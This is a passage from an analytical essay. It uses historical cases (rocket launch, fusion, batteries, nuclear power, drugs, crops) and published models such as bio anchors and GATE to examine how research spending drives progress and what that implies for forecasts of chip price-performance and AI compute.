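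The recovery is also far from complete. If costs had kept falling by 12% a year after 1972, they would have reached the 2025 level in about 1985, so by that standard launch is still 40 years behind. The standard may be unfair, because the first rockets were tiny and easy to improve on, and few technologies keep up their early pace. Still, SpaceX's $390 million bought a large one-off gain without returning costs to their earlier trend.

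Going beyond the old frontier has cost far more. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026) reports that SpaceX had spent over $15 billion on its next rocket, Starship, by May 2026, including about $3 billion in 2025. That is nearly 40 times the cost of developing Falcon 9, and Starship was still a prototype in mid-2026. Starship is a more ambitious project, though, because it is much larger and SpaceX intends to reuse all of it. Terzi and Nicoli's launch costs exclude development, so their falling curve doesn't show what the recovery cost.

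The launch record also gives some evidence on whether progress comes from production. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*, a summary of the same research, reports that costs fell by 44% with each doubling of total payload after 1989, compared with 17% before. The higher figure is weak evidence of faster learning because payload grew by only 4% a year from 2000 to 2019, and dividing the fall in costs among few doublings makes the effect of each look large. Within a single family of rockets, costs fell by only about 6% per doubling. Most of the savings came from switching to different rockets, so practice at building the same ones cannot have been the main cause.

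### Fusion

Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five possible budgets and the expected result of each. The largest budget would lead to a demonstration power plant in 1990, and three smaller ones would lead to a plant in 1993, 1998 or 2005. The smallest budget kept spending roughly flat and might never lead to a plant.

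Congress did not fund any of the faster fusion schedules. US spending on magnetic fusion, the main approach, peaked at about $470 million in 1984. By 1996 it had fallen to about $240 million, a drop of well over half after inflation. The government's fusion science budget had risen to $790 million by 2024, but this was still below the 1984 level after inflation.

Physicists judge a fusion experiment by multiplying the density of its fuel, the temperature, and how long it holds its heat. The best results on this measure doubled about every two years from 1970 until the late 1990s, as fast as Moore's law. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. The records then stopped, and no magnetic machine had beaten JET's ratio of output to heating by the time JET closed in 2023. ITER, a much larger international machine, should beat it, but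 the start of its research has been delayed to 2034.

Fusion progress did not slow until years after the budget cuts. Governments had approved JET and its American rival in the 1970s, so the experiments of the 1990s still relied on money committed before the cuts. An observer in 1995 would have concluded that a decade of falling budgets had done no harm. Cuts to chip research could also have a delayed effect, although new process nodes take years to develop rather than decades.

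The plan's lowest budget points to another weakness in the research equation, which assumes that a small budget delays a result but never prevents it. Fusion advances through a few very large machines, and a budget too small to build one can prevent the result altogether. Chipmakers face a similar problem with factories that cost over $10 billion.

It is impossible to know whether more money would have produced a fusion power plant by 1990. The plan came from people who wanted the funding, and fusion researchers have often been too optimistic about dates. ITER's long delays have also had more to do with management and faulty parts than with a lack of money. A better test of how funding affects progress in fusion is now under way, because private companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, but none had sold any electricity by then.

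### Rechargeable batteries

For most of the twentieth century, the main rechargeable batteries were lead-acid, invented in 1859, and nickel-cadmium, invented in 1899. Both held roughly 30 to 60 watt-hours per kilogram. Sony's first commercial lithium-ion battery, released in 1991, held about 80, and good lithium-ion cells now hold 250 to 300.

Prices fell much faster. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2021 that the price of lithium-ion cells per unit of storage had dropped by 97% since 1991, or about 13% a year. The market researcher BloombergNEF put the average price of a complete battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from over $1,000 in 2010.

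Nobody has a good record of what companies spent on battery research before 1990, so it is hard to say how much of the slow period was due to earlier neglect. Thomas Edison worked for about ten years on a nickel-iron battery for electric cars, but petrol cars took the market. After the oil crisis of 1973, Exxon paid for some of the first work on rechargeable lithium batteries, then dropped it in the early 1980s. Exxon's withdrawal did little to slow the field, since researchers in Oxford and Japan carried on and solved the main problems by 1985.

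Later funding was much larger. In 1991 the US government and the three big American carmakers set up a battery research consortium with a budget of about $260 million. In 2009 the government's stimulus programme provided $2.4 billion for batteries and electric vehicles. But by then, makers of camcorders, phones and laptops had been paying for better batteries for nearly 20 years.

In a second study, Ziegler, Trancik and Juhyun Song attributed more than half of the fall in lithium-ion costs between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to research, mostly in chemistry and materials, and most of the rest to economies of scale. So research money does seem to have brought faster progress. But lithium-ion cells were expensive when they went on sale and then improved steadily for over 30 years, rather than leaping to where batteries would have been without the slow decades. This is a lasting change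 in the growth rate, and it is weak evidence about what it costs to make up for lost time.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the clearest case of rising costs. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compiled construction costs for reactors in seven countries. American reactors begun in 1967 cost about $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, excluding interest. Those begun in 1972 cost about $1,800–2,500, even though they were finished before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Some reactors still under construction at the time of the accident cost more than $10,000 per kilowatt.

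A lack of research cannot have started the rise in nuclear costs. Government spending on nuclear research was still rising in the early 1970s and peaked late in that decade. It then collapsed, and by 1998 the US Department of Energy was spending almost nothing on new reactor research, but costs had already been climbing for 30 years.

Regulation is a better explanation, but only a partial one. New safety rules added materials and inspections, and sometimes forced builders to redo finished work. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates, Trancik and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72% of the cost increase among American plants built between 1976 and 1987. Safety requirements explained part of that, but builders had also become much less productive, and later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first.

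Lost experience probably explains more of the recent costs. When work began on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, American companies had not started and finished a new reactor in over 30 years. The pair cost about $35 billion including financing, against an original estimate of $14 billion, and the second began commercial operation in 2024, seven years late. Costs fell in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors.

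The gap in American nuclear construction is the most worrying of these cases for chips. The industry kept its designs and textbooks but lost trained welders, experienced managers and reliable suppliers, and renewed funding did not quickly bring them back. A chip factory also depends on skills that nobody has fully written down, so a long pause could do more damage than the research equation implies. But a reactor is a huge construction project, and much of what went wrong at Vogtle was ordinary building work, so the comparison is closer for new chip factories than for chip research.

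### Two comparisons without a gap

Research spending on medicines has never had a long gap. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly 80-fold fall. They called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" suggests several causes. A new drug has to be better than all the good ones that already exist, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious after each scandal. Companies have tended to add staff and money without much thought, and have put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target. The decline seems to have stopped in about 2010, after 60 years.

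The number of drugs approved each year stayed fairly flat while annual spending doubled every nine years. That could mean λ is close to zero, or that finding a worthwhile drug became 80 times harder. The same ambiguity exists for chips, and the drug record doesn't resolve it. It does show that large and growing budgets don't guarantee steady progress.

Crops have also become harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields and at a similar rate for treatments that reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85% of the US firms in their sample.

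Cotton is the main exception. On the broader of two measures, which includes research on protecting crops from pests and weeds, research effort on cotton less than doubled over 40 years while yields kept rising. Effort on wheat roughly doubled, and wheat yields also kept rising, though more slowly than before. Growth of 1–2% a year is almost flat compared with the growth of chip research, so a technology can keep improving for decades without large increases in its research budget. But cotton growers also benefited from genetic engineering that seed companies had developed for several crops, and the cotton budget doesn't include all of that work.

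| Technology | Research money | Progress | After more money arrived | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital launch | NASA's budget fell steeply after 1966 | Costs flat from the early 1970s to the early 1990s | Failure in the 1990s, then a sevenfold fall by 2010 | Little competition or interest in low cost |
| Fusion | US budget fell by over half, 1984–96 | Fast until the late 1990s, then stalled | Too early to tell | Huge machines, poor management |
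| Batteries | Poorly recorded before 1990 | Slow until 1991 | Prices fell 13% a year for decades | New uses created demand |
| Nuclear power | Rose until the late 1970s, then collapsed | US costs rose from 1967 | Vogtle far over budget | Regulation, lost experience |
| Medicines | Grew about 8% a year | Approvals roughly flat | No gap | Better existing drugs, stricter rules |
| Cotton and wheat | Grew 1–2% a year on the broad measure | Yields rose | No gap | Advances made for other crops |

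Only in launch and fusion did funding clearly fall and progress then clearly slow, and in launch the lost funding was probably not the main cause. None of the six cases gives a clean estimate of λ, because too many other things changed along with funding.

### Do neglected technologies jump?

The launch example suggests that when a technology gets little attention, cheap improvements may accumulate until someone funds them, and the technology then improves suddenly. Progress should be smooth in a field like chips, where thousands of engineers make each improvement as soon as it becomes possible.

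AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the largest collection of historical jumps. The group wanted to know whether AI might improve suddenly, and it examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, partly by asking the public for suggestions, and then searched for data that could confirm the jump.

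They measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a 95-year jump. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be well outside it.

Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

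- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858
- the second one, in 1866
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile, in 1957
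- a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, found in 1987

These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. That is an upper limit on how common such jumps are, since the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. A comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post that lists other possible jumps, makes the same point about selection. It also notes that AI Impacts had investigated eight of the technologies in the post. The post described seven of the eight as plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts found a jump in only three. People's impressions of which inventions were sudden are evidently not very reliable.

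*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that several jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could carry enough fuel for the trip. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Missiles were similar, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Nuclear weapons instead drew on newly discovered physics and on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

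Some of the others do look like the result of neglect. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air. This may have been possible for some time, but nobody had wanted such an inaccurate weapon until Germany set out to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea, and it lost money for years. The first Atlantic cable took eight years to replace after it failed, mostly for lack of support.

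Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the smaller and less certain ones, while all other trends averaged 0.7. The researchers found only two jumps in total, neither large, in six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for. We would expect this if neglect allows jumps, because people usually put more effort into a product's main purpose than into one of its features. But nobody measured the effort. Grace lists whether trends jump less when people work harder on them as a question for future research.

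### How the measure favours slow trends

Measuring jumps in years of progress makes them look bigger in technologies that were improving slowly. Launch costs fell by an average of 2.9% a year over the whole period, so a sevenfold cut equals about 65 years of progress. Chip density doubles every two years, so a sevenfold rise equals less than six. Such a rise would surprise chip companies, but AI Impacts would not have counted it because it ignored jumps of less than ten years.

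For chips to make a 100-year jump, density would have to double 50 times at once, an impossible increase of about a million billion times. The absence of large jumps in fast-moving fields is therefore partly a result of how AI Impacts defined a jump. This removes some of the apparent support for the idea about neglect, though it doesn't make the idea wrong.

Several of the study's examples also fit the idea badly. The Manhattan Project was one of the most expensive research programmes in history, yet it produced the largest robust jump of the modern era. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in deaths from syphilis, because earlier treatments were already reducing them quickly. Particle accelerators and long-distance communications do fit the idea, since they were well funded and improved smoothly. But we hear much less about neglected technologies that stayed bad after someone spent money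 on them, such as the X-33.

Jumps in cost seem to be rarer than jumps in performance, though the study looked at few measures of cost. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The effect of the printing press on book prices was too uncertain to count as a jump. These findings give little reason to expect a sudden jump in computing per dollar.

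Grace also noticed that in 14 of the 15 trends where the rate of progress changed sharply, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump, a pattern that fits batteries well. A new approach often matters more for the faster growth that follows than for the initial jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after the 1987 ceramic, compared with 0.41 before.

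### Can the steady-budget view survive these cases?

Part of the idea about neglect follows from the steady-budget view itself. When λ is low, the first researchers in a field achieve far more than the last ones, so new money should speed up progress much more in a neglected field than in a fully funded one. With λ = 0.4, raising a field's budget from 1% to 10% of the normal level adds 0.24 of a normal year's progress each year. Adding the same amount of money to a field that already has its full budget adds only 0.035, about a seventh as much.

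The problem with this view is that making up lost time can cost little. SpaceX closed much of a long gap for less than NASA had once spent in a year. Supporters can reply that SpaceX and the battery makers also used the results of other people who had kept working during the gap, and did not pay for that work.

Space launch provides good evidence for this. NASA developed a simple, cheap engine called Fastrac but abandoned it in 2001. According to NASA, SpaceX used much of Fastrac's design and technology in the first version of its Merlin engine. Merlin also has a type of fuel injector that first flew in the landing engine of the Apollo lunar module. Its turbopump, which forces fuel into the engine at high pressure, came from Barber-Nichols, a supplier that had worked on Fastrac. In *Rocket Engine Turbopumps*, the company credits that experience for helping it deliver the first unit less than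 a year after design work began.

The aerospace industry had also kept innovating. Gaetani and Whalley found that the largest rise in American space patents came in the 1990s, well before SpaceX, and that established companies have always held most of them. The rise was mainly in satellites and communications, so it helped rocket builders less than the total suggests. But rocket builders could also use decades of progress in electronics, software and automated manufacturing unrelated to space.

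Battery makers borrowed even more from other industries. Sony could adapt equipment it already used to coat magnetic tape, because the electrodes of a lithium-ion cell are also thin coated films. Tesla's first car, in 2008, ran on nearly 7,000 laptop-type cells, whose development laptop buyers had already paid for. Fusion may benefit next, since several of the new companies plan to use magnets made from close relatives of the ceramic that caused the jump of 1987. Those ceramics did not exist when the US government wrote its plan.

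This reply convincingly explains why the costs were so low, but it only partly defends the steady-budget view. Even if we count every dollar that NASA put into the X-33 and X-34 as useful and add it to what SpaceX spent, the total is only about $1.5 billion, little more than the Saturn V cost in one year. Most of the saving must have come from research that NASA and the military had finished before the gap began. That knowledge had kept its value for more than 30 years, which is encouraging for any field that might have to pause. It probably also helped that some of the people stayed, a continuity that American reactor builders lacked. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who had tested engines since the days of the Shuttle, worked with SpaceX on Merlin and added the results to records that go back to the Saturn V.

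The chip industry could borrow less from other industries. It does use some outside technology. For instance, the powerful laser in an EUV machine comes from Trumpf, a German company that makes lasers for cutting metal. Progress in chemistry, optics and design software would also continue if chip research stopped. But no other industry needs to print features a few nanometres wide on millions of wafers a year, so none would work out how to make the next process node in the meantime. In electronics, other industries mostly borrow from chip research, which produced the cheap computers that helped SpaceX design its rockets.

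So after a shared pause, the chip industry would be more like SpaceX today, which has to fund each Starship advance itself, than like SpaceX in 2002.

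## What each view implies for hardware forecasts

Every forecast of computing prices depends on an assumption about chip research. Someone who extends a price trend to 2045 assumes either that research will keep growing as it did while the trend formed, or that its growth does not affect the trend. Forecasters who include research in their models have to choose a value for λ.

### Cotra's trend in time

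In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI as capable as a person, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then worked out when a company could afford that much. The date depended on how fast computing got cheaper, how fast companies raised their spending and how fast algorithms improved, with no separate role for research budgets. The forecast put human-level AI in about the 2050s.

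*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares these assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025. Cotra was "pretty close" on price-performance and spending. The large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. As a result, computing power adjusted for better algorithms grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

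The hardware assumption therefore did well, but the test was easy. Chip firms' research budgets grew over those five years, so both the steady-budget view and the growing-budget view would have predicted continued progress. The result doesn't show what would happen to prices if research stopped growing.

Cotra's critics also made reasonable objections to the method. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model used a single fixed value, rather than a range, for the time computing prices take to halve. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the whole forecast a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That assumption matters less if human-level AI comes early, because the trend would then need to hold for fewer years.

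### Davidson, GATE and the research equation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff added a feedback loop that Cotra had left out. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe how better AI automates more tasks and so speeds up hardware research, which makes computing cheaper and leads to better AI. Modeling this loop requires an equation for how much progress a given amount of research produces.

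Davidson estimated from data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 that each 1% of growth in hardware research had produced about 5.2% growth in price-performance (range 4.3% to 7.1%). This ratio, λ/β, is close to the ratio for chip density, which is 35/6.8, or 5.1. But the ratio does not determine λ itself. The model has a separate "parallelization penalty" for research that many people do at once. Kannegieter, who reviewed the model on LessWrong, found that with the penalty at 0.7, full automation came in 2027 under one set of other assumptions and in 2040 under another.

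*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the world economy, uses the research equation for hardware with one change: the input is money instead of researchers. Its main default values are:

- λ = 0.14
- β = 0.077
- $100 billion a year of hardware research at the start of 2025
- price-performance growing by 27.5% a year at the start, which is well below the 49% that Epoch AI has since measured for AI chips

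The $100 billion figure is a guess extrapolated from Intel's R&D spending, which was $17.5 billion in 2022. GATE's developers assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow Zipf's law, so the second-largest is half of Intel's, the third-largest is a third, and so on. The total is about 5.2 times Intel's budget, or about $90 billion, which they rounded up.

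The same rule would give the top 20 firms only $63 billion, but the 20 largest chip companies spent nearly $99 billion in 2024. Growth between 2022 and 2024 explains part of the difference. The error matters little because the developers chose the constant θ so that the model starts at 27.5% growth whatever the initial budget. A wrong total only changes how much difference an extra dollar makes.

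### Where the 0.14 comes from

The value of λ has a weaker basis. GATE's developers multiplied two numbers, 0.4 and 0.35.

The figure of 0.4 comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each accepted change improves its play, and researchers can convert that gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measure effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Chess provided by far the best data, but testing a chess program is very different from developing a manufacturing process, because many tests can run at once, while a chip engineer may wait weeks for a wafer.

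The two fields also differ in the long-run ratio λ/β, the only measure on which we can compare them. Epoch AI estimated it at 0.83 for Stockfish, with a standard error of 0.15, while for chips it is about 5. Since long-run returns are six times as high for chips, their λ could easily be different too.

λ is also hard to estimate, even with better data. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), the study behind the chess figure, proposes that any measure of research effort should at least fit the record of progress better than λ = 0, which would mean that effort has no effect. The study reports that often no measure passes this test.

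The exponent of 0.35 is meant to capture how much research work increases when spending rises. If spending doubles, the number of researchers grows by a factor of only 2^0.35, or 1.27, because much of the money goes into higher pay for scarce specialists. GATE's explanation of the figure cites no study. The figure is plausible for a sudden surge in spending, but less so over 20 years.

The 0.14 figure describes how progress responds to money when specialists are scarce, while the 0.4 figure describes how it responds to the researchers that the money can hire.

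GATE's developers describe the chess result as only a weak anchor, and their range for λ is wide, from 0.0625 to 1. The lower end comes from multiplying 0.25, the figure the text appears to give, by an elasticity of 0.25. Doubling research spending would speed up progress by 4% at the low end of the range and by 100% at the high end.

Older research narrows this down only a little. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates of what appears to be the same exponent. In studies of American patents, estimates by Kortum and by Hall and colleagues range from 0.12 to 0.34. Porter and Stern's estimates for groups of rich countries range from 0.20 to 0.85. None of these measure chip progress, and the number of patents is a poor guide to the value of research. Still, they make 0.4 look more typical than 0.14 or 1.

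GATE's default λ and β are also an odd combination. The developers got β by dividing 0.4 by Davidson's 5.2, but used 0.14 for λ, which makes the ratio of λ to β only 1.8. In GATE, research spending must therefore grow by about 15% a year to keep progress at 27.5% a year, compared with about 5% if the ratio were 5.2. GATE's forecast for a freeze in research budgets is therefore less optimistic than you would expect from its low λ.

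### Flat, halved and doubled research

An example shows how much λ matters. Suppose growth has been steady at 35% a year while research effort grew 6.8% a year, and effort then stops growing.

1. With effort constant, the growth rate falls only because the technology gets harder to improve. Each 1% improvement cuts the growth rate by β%.
2. If growth is *g*, its reciprocal 1/*g* therefore rises by β every year.
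3. Growth after *t* years is then 0.35 / (1 + 0.35 × β × t).
4. Because growth was steady before, 0.35 × β must equal 0.068 × λ.

This gives:

**growth after t years = 0.35 / (1 + 0.068 × λ × t)**

After ten years, growth is 21% with λ = 1, 27.5% with λ = 0.4 and 32% with λ = 0.14. Growth halves in about 15 years with λ = 1, 37 years with λ = 0.4 and 105 years with λ = 0.14.

The next table adds two cases, in which the industry immediately halves or doubles its research effort and then holds it flat. Each entry gives the growth rate after ten years and the total improvement by then. If effort instead kept growing by 6.8% a year, the total improvement would be 33-fold.

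| Research effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 21%, 14-fold | 27.5%, 22-fold | 32%, 28-fold |
| Halved, then flat | 13%, 4.5-fold | 22%, 11-fold | 29%, 21-fold |
| Doubled, then flat | 30%, 83-fold | 34%, 52-fold | 35%, 39-fold |

After ten years, the hardware forecasts for halved and doubled research differ 18-fold if λ = 1, but less than twofold if λ = 0.14.

The calculation can instead use Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for AI chips. This is equivalent to a continuous rate of 40%, compared with the continuous rate of 35% in the example. The table below gives the results as ordinary yearly growth. If the trend continued, AI chips would improve 54-fold over ten years.

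| Research effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 27%, 21-fold | 37%, 34-fold | 44%, 45-fold |
| Halved, then flat | 16%, 6-fold | 28%, 16-fold | 40%, 32-fold |
| Doubled, then flat | 40%, 154-fold | 47%, 90-fold | 49%, 65-fold |

This assumes that effort growth of 6.8% a year was enough to sustain the 49% pace of progress. In 2024, research by the 20 largest chip firms grew about twice that fast. If the current pace depends on such fast growth, flat effort would slow progress more, to 18% after ten years with λ = 1 and to 29% with λ = 0.4.

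The starting rate is about as uncertain as λ. Epoch AI's confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. With flat effort and λ = 0.4, those two rates fall to 27% and 49% a year after ten years, a wider spread than the table shows between λ = 1 and λ = 0.14. A forecast that varies λ but fixes the starting rate at 49% therefore understates the uncertainty.

### The dispute over a spending plateau

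Vladimir Nesov's 2025 forum post *Slowdown After 2028* started a debate about what will happen when companies stop raising their spending on AI chips. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest AI training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because spending was growing 2.35-fold, while price-performance was growing about 1.4-fold. At that pace, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which Nesov thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful. Growth would then slow to the 1.4-fold a year that comes from price-performance, and it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028.

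One participant in the discussion objected that even 1.4-fold was too optimistic. Steady hardware progress has needed ever more research, and chip sales pay for that research. If spending on chips levels off, Nvidia's research budget will too, and hardware gains should drop to nearly zero.

Another participant expected gains of about 1.4-fold a year to continue until 2045, assuming no human-level AI before then. In this estimate, operations per second from a given area of silicon would grow 1.25-fold a year. Nvidia's profit margin would shrink, bringing a one-off fourfold gain, and manufacturing costs would fall by about 5% a year. Spread over two decades, lower margins and manufacturing costs would together contribute a further factor of about 1.1 a year.

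The prediction of nearly zero growth seems to hold only in the very long run, not over the next few decades. In the research equation, growth approaches zero if effort never rises again, but extremely slowly. With λ = 1 and flat effort, growth of 35% a year would take about 130 years to fall to 3.5%. Even with a budget frozen in dollars and pay rising by 3% a year, annual growth after ten years is 16% with λ = 1, 25% with λ = 0.4 and 31% with λ = 0.14.

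For growth to fall below 5% within ten years, the industry would have to cut its research by about 84% with λ = 1, or by more than 99% with λ = 0.4. Without such cuts, a pessimistic forecast depends on research problems suddenly becoming much harder or on hardware reaching a physical limit.

The optimistic forecast needs fewer extreme assumptions, but it still needs several favourable ones. If progress starts at 49% a year and research stays flat for 20 years, the average gain would be 1.29-fold a year with λ = 1, 1.38-fold with λ = 0.4 and 1.44-fold with λ = 0.14. So 1.4-fold is a reasonable guess if λ is 0.4 or lower and the current rate is as high as Epoch AI estimates. If the starting rate is 36%, even λ = 0.14 gives only about 1.32-fold.

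Some of the optimist's assumptions look too generous. The 1.25-fold figure was based on transistor density growing by only 10–20% a year, but TSMC's move from 3 nm to 2 nm raised overall chip density by about 15% in three years, or 5% a year. Better designs and packaging would have to make up the difference.

Given its current profit margin, Nvidia could provide a fourfold gain only by selling its chips for no more than they cost to make, which would leave nothing to pay for research. Data-centre owners would gain less than fourfold, since chips are only part of what they buy. By one estimate in the discussion, Nvidia's products account for $22 billion of the roughly $50 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. If those products cost a quarter as much, the data centre would be only about a third cheaper.

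Nesov treated 1.4-fold as a starting point to adjust, not as a confident prediction. The research equation gives a rough size for the adjustment. If research effort stops growing in 2028, the second 2,000-fold increase takes about 25 years instead of 22 with λ = 0.14, 31 years with λ = 0.4 and 54 years with λ = 1.

In a later exchange, Nesov and another participant agreed that a complete plateau was unlikely. Both found spending growth of about 10% a year after inflation roughly plausible, though Nesov expected a crash and recovery instead of smooth growth. If chip research grew at the same rate, research effort would rise about as fast as it has historically, or faster. None of the views about research budgets would then imply a slowdown, so much of the dispute depends on whether "plateau" means no growth or slow growth.

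### Rock's law and physical limits

The research equation leaves out the cost of factories. In another forum discussion, a commenter who works in a related industry argued that anyone who extends Moore's law far into the future must explain why Rock's law, which says that the cost of a new chip factory doubles every four years, will not continue as well. A TSMC factory that opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If factory costs keep doubling at that rate and the world economy doubles every 25 years, a single factory would cost the world's entire yearly output by about 2080.

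More expensive factories have so far made up for their cost by producing more chips. When one plant costs more than the industry can raise, a smaller plant may be affordable but much less efficient, because some equipment can't be scaled down. An EUV machine, for example, needs a laser strong enough to turn tin into plasma, and a weaker one would produce no useful light.

The commenter calculated that if factory costs could grow only as fast as the economy, they would grow at about a sixth of their current rate. If those costs had been driving progress, price-performance would take about 20 years to double instead of the current three and a half. This argument resembles the growing-budget view, but with factory spending in place of research spending.

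The objection is weak over ten years but strong over 25. If factory costs followed Rock's law, a new factory would cost about $270 billion by 2036. The largest buyers of AI chips might still be able to pay for it together, though with great strain. By 2051, a new factory would cost $3.7 trillion, or almost 2% of world output. Long before then, chipmakers would have to find a cheaper way to improve chips or accept slower progress.

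Stacking transistors in layers is one possible route to further progress, but each extra layer currently needs more manufacturing steps. If every step has a 1% chance of ruining a chip, about 90% of chips survive ten steps and about 37% survive 100.

GATE is unusual in including a physical limit on price-performance. Growth is multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling:

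**factor = (log of the ceiling − log of the current level) / (log of the ceiling − log of the starting level)**

The default ceiling is 100,000 times the starting level, or five tenfold steps. After a tenfold improvement, growth is a fifth slower than it would otherwise be, and after a hundredfold improvement, two fifths slower.

The developers based the ceiling on how little energy ordinary silicon chips could use per operation, a tenfold fall in electricity prices and chips that last ten years. However, they used the energy limit for 4-bit numbers, while the model's starting level is the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's H100. By their own conversion, the 16-bit limit is 16 times lower, so a 16-bit ceiling would be only about 10,000 times the starting level. Their stated range of a hundredfold in either direction easily covers this error.

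The limit matters more than λ in long forecasts. At 49% a year, performance per dollar would rise 21,000-fold in 25 years. With GATE's default ceiling, the same research would raise it only about 800-fold. But the formula slows progress from the start, whereas engineers may not notice a physical limit until they are close to it. The ceiling also applies only to today's kind of chip. It is a good reason to doubt that growth will stay constant for 25 years, but not strong evidence for any particular curve.

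### A crash in funding or a surge of AI researchers

Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Sales pay for most chip research, so a fall in share prices doesn't cut research directly. It would become a funding shock if the doubts about AI behind the fall also led companies to buy fewer chips, or if chip design startups could no longer raise money.

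Even a research slump as deep as that of 2001 and 2002 would set the industry back only about five months with λ = 1, and less with a lower λ. A delay that short would be hard to see in chip prices. In a glut, buyers might get more computing per dollar for a while, as sellers cut their prices. A fall in share prices is therefore a poor reason to change a ten-year hardware forecast much, unless it begins a lasting plateau.

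AI could also raise research effort far above its trend. If AI systems did the work of 99 extra researchers for every human researcher, effort would rise 100-fold. Under the research equation, progress would then be 100 times as fast with λ = 1, 6.3 times with λ = 0.4 and 1.9 times with λ = 0.14.

The lowest value, GATE's 0.14, may be the wrong one to use here because it includes the factor of 0.35 for the difficulty of turning money into more researchers. If a chip company could rent AI engineers by the hour, that difficulty would largely disappear, and λ for spending would move towards 0.4.

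But λ may not stay fixed over such a large jump. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that the standard equation allows progress to become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers join in. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity will not double within ten minutes however many engineers arrive, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. A field can use only a limited amount of research effort at any given time.

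Better tools can raise the limit on how much research can proceed in parallel. Accurate simulations let engineers test many ideas at once, and AI researchers can share their notes and results more easily than people can. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could raise the limit by a large, one-off amount. After that, the outcome depends on whether the tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, which hardly anyone has measured.

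AI probably can't speed up chip manufacturing as much as chip design. It can help lay out circuits or search for faults in software, but wafers still take weeks to pass through a factory. Suppose a new node takes three years to develop, and engineers spend half of that time waiting for wafers and machines. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the node would still take a year and a half, so progress would be only twice as fast. Anyone who expects a larger speedup needs to explain how AI would shorten the physical steps or make them unnecessary.

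### From cheaper chips to better AI

AI forecasters need to know how much computing power companies will have, which depends on spending as well as price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar is growing 1.49-fold a year, so growth in spending must account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. The computing used to train leading language models has grown faster, about fivefold a year since 2020.

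If spending on AI chips stopped growing tomorrow, growth in the computing power sold would immediately fall from 2.5-fold to 1.49-fold a year, before research budgets had any effect on new chips. Growth in the total in use would slow more gradually. Hardware improvements only affect newly bought chips, and *GATE* assumes that the existing stock loses about 30% of its capacity each year.

The effect on AI could be large. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. The length they complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The argument has four steps:

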